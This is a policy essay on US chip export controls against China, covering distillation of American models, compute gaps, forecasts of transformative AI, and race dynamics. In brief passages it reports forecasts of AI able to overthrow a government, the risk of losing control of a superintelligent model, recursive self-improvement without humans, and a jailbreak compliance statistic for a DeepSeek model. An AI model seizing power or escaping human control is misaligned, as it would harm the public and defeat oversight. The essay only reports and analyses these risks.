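The White House science office issued a memo on distillation in the spring of 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. AI companies have probably done more to stop it. According to Parekh's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation far more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now give worse answers to suspicious accounts and put a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could later help identify models trained on it.

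In October, DeepSeek researchers discussed what would happen if they lost access completely. They estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to nine months. Under the formula's assumptions, the extra three to six months would be equivalent to losing between 40% and 63% of their effective compute. This is a large effect, though somewhat smaller than Epoch AI's several-fold saving. The estimate comes from people who know how their models were trained, but the account of their internal discussion is secondhand.

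Completely stopping Chinese developers from copying American models will be difficult. Chinese users can reach these models through "transfer stations", companies that pass on requests and hide where they came from. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If one Chinese developer copies a capability and publishes the weights, others can train on that model without using an American one. Chinese developers can also pay people to write training data, which is slower and costs more.

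Blocking distillation would also change who benefits from American progress. Qi points out that better American models used to be better teachers, so each release helped Chinese developers to follow. Without those models to learn from, their own supply of compute will matter more. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, single out distillation, arguing that it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is easier to fix than most other ways China draws on American technology.

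### One large project against several rivals

No single developer can use all of the AI compute in American hands. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to cloud customers. The leading developers also compete and keep their work secret, so they repeat many of one another's experiments.

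China could in principle put most of its compute into one project. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e, and Chinese companies had access to about 2.7 million:

1.74 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 64%

A project with roughly two thirds of China's compute would therefore have matched the largest American developer's compute, even though America had about six times as much as China in total. Pooling that compute would have been very difficult in practice, because the chips were of many types and spread over many sites, some abroad, and Beijing would have had to take them from companies that were using them.

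China seems to be losing the option of matching OpenAI's compute by pooling all of its own in one project. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, to around 7 million H100 equivalents. If China adds 1.1 million H100 equivalents of domestic chips and smuggles in as much compute as it did in 2025, its companies will have about 4.3 million, plus any increase in rentals.

Matching one of OpenAI's models, however, takes less compute than matching the whole company, which also uses compute to run experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many copies or try as many designs. This probably explains why Chinese developers have stayed close with so little compute. Staying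 close will become harder if the largest training runs keep growing, especially for developers using weaker chips.

American compute is also becoming more concentrated without any government order. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't expect the trend to continue smoothly, but total American compute may become a better guide to what the leading developers can do.

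### What total compute buys

The main counterargument is that a good model is worth much more if a country can run many copies of it. RAND suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as much compute, that country can employ about ten times as many. These employees can write software, design drugs or look for security flaws. They can also do AI research, which might turn a lead in compute into a lead in models.

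Distillation helps a follower less here because a copied model still needs chips to run, though the copy can be smaller and so need fewer of them. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models in both countries, so the ratio of how much AI each can run stays about the same.

Concentration also has a high price by this measure. If China had put 1.74 million of its 2.7 million H100e into one project at the end of 2025, it would have had less than 1 million left for everything else. America had about 16 million on its soil. Leaving out OpenAI's share, the American advantage in the remaining compute would have been:

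(16 − 1.74) ÷ (2.7 − 1.74) ≈ 15

China would have matched one American developer and increased America's advantage everywhere else from six times to 15.

The reply is weaker for uses that need little compute. An army that wants an AI system to plan supplies or control drones may need only a few thousand chips, and China has plenty for that. A tenth as many AI employees may do much more than a tenth of the useful work if the government gives them the most valuable jobs first. Cheap models may also be enough for most buyers. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that 98% of customers would not pay 10 to 20 times more for a model that is 1% or 2% better.

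A country with more compute may not use it well. Much of America's compute serves advertising and video recommendations, which do little for defence or research. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, concedes that China could make up for weaker models if it adopted AI in its economy and security services faster than America did.

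## How the case for the controls depends on when transformative AI arrives

A seven-month lead over China would matter little if AI improved gradually for another 30 years, but it could matter enormously if transformative AI arrived during those seven months. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. Supporters of the export controls therefore rely on a forecast of when it will arrive, and on several other assumptions they don't always state.

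### Four assumptions behind the controls

Supporters of the controls assume that AI keeps improving as developers use more compute. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The assumption would be false if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers with little compute regularly produced the best ones. Neither has happened. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

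People disagree about how much AI progress comes from compute. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that most advances had come from better algorithms, and that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute. *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) cites an Epoch AI study that credited 60% to 95% of recent gains to more compute and data.

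The forecast that transformative AI will come soon rests partly on the belief that more compute will keep making models better. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many AI company leaders expect models to keep improving predictably with size, data and compute, which could produce superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) within three to five years. A Wall Street Journal opinion article supporting strong controls, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027. These forecasts would fail if progress levelled off for years, or if AI excelled at software and mathematics but changed little else.

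The evidence from 2026 points towards faster progress. In the spring, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, one of them 27 years old. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Neither result shows how quickly AI will change factories, hospitals or armies.

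Supporters also assume that an American lead when transformative AI arrives will last. It wouldn't if China copied or stole the transformative model within weeks, or if America lost control of the model. Chinese developers have usually matched American models within about eight months. That record weakens the assumption, but it may not apply because none of those models was transformative.

The remaining assumption is that China can't replace American chips before transformative AI arrives. It would be wrong if China made tens of millions of competitive chips a year. With Huawei producing about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, the assumption looks fairly safe until 2030 and much less so in the late 2030s. However, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese developers' compute shortage partly to limited capital, so some of the gap would probably remain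 without the controls.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, tested a different set of assumptions, which concern whether American policy would work:

- controls would throttle Chinese chipmaking;
- Chinese AI would stay largely in its home market;
- other countries' dependence on American technology would let Washington set conditions;
- American developers could stop rivals from copying their expensive models;
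- demand for energy would rise with demand for AI.

Rhodium, which sells research on China, found weaknesses in each assumption. Nearly two years later, the assumption about Chinese chipmaking has held up better than the assumption that Chinese AI would stay in China, since even American data centres now run Chinese models. Rhodium also reported that BIS officials expected the controls to have more effect as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. The compute gap seems to have widened since then, but the gap between American and Chinese models shrank for a time before apparently widening in late 2026.

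### When forecasters expect transformative AI

The table gives forecasts from the last four months of 2026. They come from Patel's podcasts *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), *Paul Christiano* (2026) and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026); 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of another episode; and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

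| Forecaster | Forecast | Position or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | A one in three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | Member of OpenAI's board |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027; over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project |
| Shane Legg | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Co-founder of Google DeepMind |
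| John Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all mental work done on a computer in three to four years | Chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Podcaster who covers AI |
| Ege Erdil | 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize |

These people are forecasting different things. Legg's "Minimal AGI" means AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, which is a much lower bar than full automation. Most of the forecasters also have a stake in AI companies, which find it easier to raise money when investors expect results soon. Erdil does too, but gives the latest dates.

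Sehgal and Harrison argue that American policy has followed expectations about when transformative AI will arrive. Fear that it was imminent led to the diffusion rule, and disappointment with the models of mid-2025 helped to end it. Expectations have since swung back toward an early arrival. A ban on chipmaking tools takes years to have its full effect, so officials who rewrite the rules whenever expectations change will often be acting on outdated forecasts.

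### The dilemma

Sehgal and Harrison, who write for the research arm of a venture capital firm, say that if transformative AI arrives within five years, American developers can use their advantage in compute to secure economic and military dominance. If it takes another decade or more, they add, the controls may speed up China's chip industry and weaken American chipmakers.

If transformative AI arrives early, it hardly matters who has the most compute in 2045. If it arrives late, 2045 might be when America needs a lead, and a lead in 2028 is useful only if it helps America stay ahead until then.

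Jake Sullivan, who helped create the controls as President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, tried to plan for both possibilities in a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the essay. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or hits limits for an extended period, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models. The table summarises what each world would mean for the controls, or for strategy where the essay barely discusses the controls.

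| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Tighten controls as far as the government can enforce them | Protect chips, models and talent; share selectively with allies |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Chip controls are useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy time | Use a brief lead to block rivals or build defences |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | Controls remain valuable, if they don't hinder sales elsewhere | Keep critical technology at home and use the comfortable lead |
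| Limited AI, easy to copy | Controls do little good and may do harm | Compete to spread American systems abroad |

The strictest controls suit only one of the eight worlds, but controls are useful in several others. They can help even without superintelligence, as long as new models are hard to copy. So showing that superintelligence is far away is not enough to justify lifting the controls.

The worlds have no dates, so they are of limited help with this dilemma. AI might stay limited until 2040 and then advance very quickly, so the right policy for one period could leave America badly placed for the next. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, protect against the worst ones, and prefer policies they can reverse. By that last test, refusing a chip licence looks better than granting one, because the government can allow sales next year but can't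 recall chips already sold. Huang would answer that a lost market is hard to recover too, since developers who have learned Huawei's software may not return.

### If transformative AI is near

Anthropic uses two scenarios for 2028 to argue for acting quickly. In the first, the United States tightens the controls and stops most copying of its models. Its best models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. American companies supply most of the world's AI, and the US government uses its advantage to strengthen computer security and to bargain with Beijing.

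In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps in the controls open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres across poorer countries. China can spare the chips for those data centres because it uses American chips at home.

Both scenarios assume that transformative AI arrives by 2028 and that Chinese chip production stays weak. They illustrate what policy might change if those assumptions are right, but can't test them. Anthropic also has a large commercial interest in holding back Chinese rivals. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the AI race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while it prepared to go public.

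The controls might also gain less time than Anthropic hopes. The next table uses the same formula as before to convert Rhodium's forecasts of the compute gap into a lag between models. It assumes that each year compute grows 2.5-fold and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Chinese lag under a transactional policy | Chinese lag under strict enforcement | Time gained |
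|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 7 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 10 months | 17 months | 7 months |

Strict enforcement therefore gains three to seven months compared with a looser policy. The gain could be smaller, because Chinese models have trailed American models by less than the formula predicts. It could also be larger if strict enforcement came with better protection against copying. A wider compute gap would also let America run more copies of its models, an advantage the table leaves out.

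Huang disputes the idea that the next few years are special. When Patel said there were a few critical years, Huang asked, "What is the critical year you're talking about?" Patel meant the years in which AI systems would become able to carry out powerful cyberattacks. Huang replied that in that case the world's AI models should all run on American technology during those years. He also said China already had more than enough compute to train such systems.

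Patel answered that there is no single threshold, because every additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. A million AI hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand. For the near term, Patel's is the stronger argument. Huang also said that America had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. Epoch AI's estimates put the lead over China at only about seven times, and a hundredfold lead would be hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has plenty of compute.

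Huang's argument is stronger if those years pass without a decisive American advantage. America would then have given up the world's second-largest computing market and would still have to compete. Huang has a clear financial interest, with a stake in Nvidia of about 3.61%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). He resigned on 12 November, but Mowshowitz reports that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated later that month.

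### If transformative AI is far off

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues for selling more chips to China. Brookings is a think tank with many funders and doesn't sell chips or models. The article says strict controls made sense in 2022, when officials believed that more compute might soon lead to superintelligence, because a delay of a few years could then have given America a permanent advantage. By early 2026, it says, larger models were bringing only modest gains and competing models had become hard to tell apart. It concludes that without a clear path to superintelligence, the controls would mainly shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese companies.

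Later results in 2026 contradicted the claim that progress had levelled off. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners less than two months after the article appeared, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

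If superintelligence were decades away, as the article's title supposes, the case for the strictest controls would be weaker, and lost sales would deserve more weight. But that alone wouldn't be enough to reject the controls. In one of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, AI stays limited and the controls still help, and a model doesn't need to be superintelligent to find thousands of security flaws.

A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose the controls help America if transformative AI arrives before 2035, but hurt it if the technology comes later, when China has its own chips. If *p* is the chance of arrival before 2035, the controls are worthwhile when:

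benefit in the early case ÷ cost in the late case > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Erdil gives a 20% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation. These are different events, but a straight line between the two estimates suggests a chance of about 36% by 2035. The benefit would then have to be at least 1.8 times the cost to justify the controls. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% before 2029, so the controls could be justified even if the benefit were smaller than the cost. A person who gave only a 10% chance before 2035 would need the benefit to be nine times the cost.

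So the controls could make sense even to Erdil, if a lead in the early case is worth about twice what America would lose in the late one. That loss might be small, since the controls strengthen China in the long run only if they speed up its chip industry by a lot and for many years. For most of the forecasters in the table, the sizes of the gain and the loss matter at least as much as the date.

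### Whether an early lead compounds

The dilemma would largely disappear if an early lead in AI lasted. Anthropic argues that it would, because a country with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build better models, which help build their successors. A lead won in 2028 might therefore last until 2045, even if China caught up in chips before then.

AI already does part of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June 2026 report by Anthropic on its progress towards this. In the full version, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group says this isn't yet possible but may be near. It considers the fundamental question to be whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

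When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). At the rates assumed above, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, so a seven-month lead is a 3.2-fold gap. If self-improvement raised growth to 100-fold a year, the same lead would be a 15-fold gap. But the follower would still reach the leader's present position in seven months, and the gap would shrink again if progress slowed.

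The lead would grow in months as well if China could run fewer AI researchers. Suppose America can run seven times as many, and that research speed rises with the square root of their number, because many experiments have to wait for earlier results. A step that takes America 12 months would take China:

12 × √7 ≈ 32 months

China would fall another 20 months behind during that step. This example leaves out copying, which has helped Chinese developers so far. The square root is also a guess, and if the number of researchers didn't affect speed, China's lag wouldn't grow.

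Self-improvement may also stall. According to 张, Schulman and two other AI researchers thought it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years, but they doubted that models could choose good research goals without people. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, suggested that further progress might require a new kind of model that existing AI can't invent. In that case the leader would stop advancing while the follower caught up.

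Theft could end the lead much faster. Christiano argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. The controls wouldn't prevent the theft, but they would limit how much China could use the stolen model, since it would need enough chips to run it.

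Anthropic also expects advanced AI to speed up semiconductor research, which could give America better chips as well as better models. But the same tools could help China. The most careful forecast puts commercial Chinese EUV production in the late 2030s. If that meant 2038 and AI tripled the pace of the work from 2030 on, the last eight years would take less than three, and the machines would be ready by about 2033. China could do this with models well behind the best ones, because its engineers would be trying to reproduce something ASML has already built. Physical testing and factory construction would probably limit the gain for both Chinese and American companies.

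### Renewing the controls for decades

A lead might also last for decades if Washington updated the controls with each generation of technology. BIS can replace old thresholds, add new kinds of chips and close gaps as it finds them, as it has done since 2022.

The difficulty is that a long series of renewals has many chances to fail. With a new generation every two years, 20 years would take ten renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeeded would be:

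0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If ten independent decisions each had a 95% chance of keeping the controls, the chance that the controls would survive all ten would be 60%. Real decisions aren't independent, and Congress could make renewal more likely by writing the controls into law. But judging by the recent record, the chance of each renewal doesn't seem close to 95%. Within 12 months, the same administration approved H200 sales to China and issued its tightest rule on remote access, and Rhodium expects policy to stay muddled.

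Even a temporary lapse in the controls could matter. While compute grows 2.5-fold a year, one year of unrestricted chip sales could supply most of the compute that China has at the end of that year. A lapse in the controls on chipmaking tools would have a slower but longer-lasting effect. Renewing the controls also works only while American and allied companies stay ahead, because a ban on a chip or a tool stops mattering once China can make an equivalent.

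### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Critics object that pursuing a lead makes AI more dangerous by speeding up the race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities America must lead in, for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. He also asks why America would still control an AI system powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Christiano gives none of the current approaches to controlling superintelligence better than even odds of working. Paul Triolo makes a related criticism in *The Cairo Review*, describing how American policymakers came to see AI as a contest that the first country to reach human-level AI would win.

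Sullivan and Feldman give the objection some support. In one of the worlds they describe, China isn't racing, but they expect it to start "overnight" if America reaches superintelligence. An American attempt to gain safety through superiority could therefore cause China to start racing.

Supporters reply that a close race is worse, because a comfortable lead would give America time to slow down. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models.

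In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes part of the objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He wants the United States to slow its own development and seek safety agreements with China while keeping the export controls. As first steps, Anthropic is waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, and delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors didn't seem to expect this restraint to cost much.

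These steps are small compared with what Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, which is an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. America's lead is too short to provide that time by itself. Chinese models have mostly been four to eight months behind, and even the widest compute gap in Rhodium's forecasts implies a lag of only 17 months. If America delayed by two years, it would lose first place unless China slowed down as well.

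Slowing AI development would take an agreement between America and China, and the controls could make one harder or easier to reach. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo, despite their different timelines, agree that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Huang also wants American and Chinese researchers to talk, though he would profit from better relations. Anthropic thinks Beijing is more likely to cooperate when America is far ahead. In September 2026, when most of the controls were already in force, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The controls therefore haven't ruled out limited cooperation, but a treaty to slow AI development would require much more of both countries.
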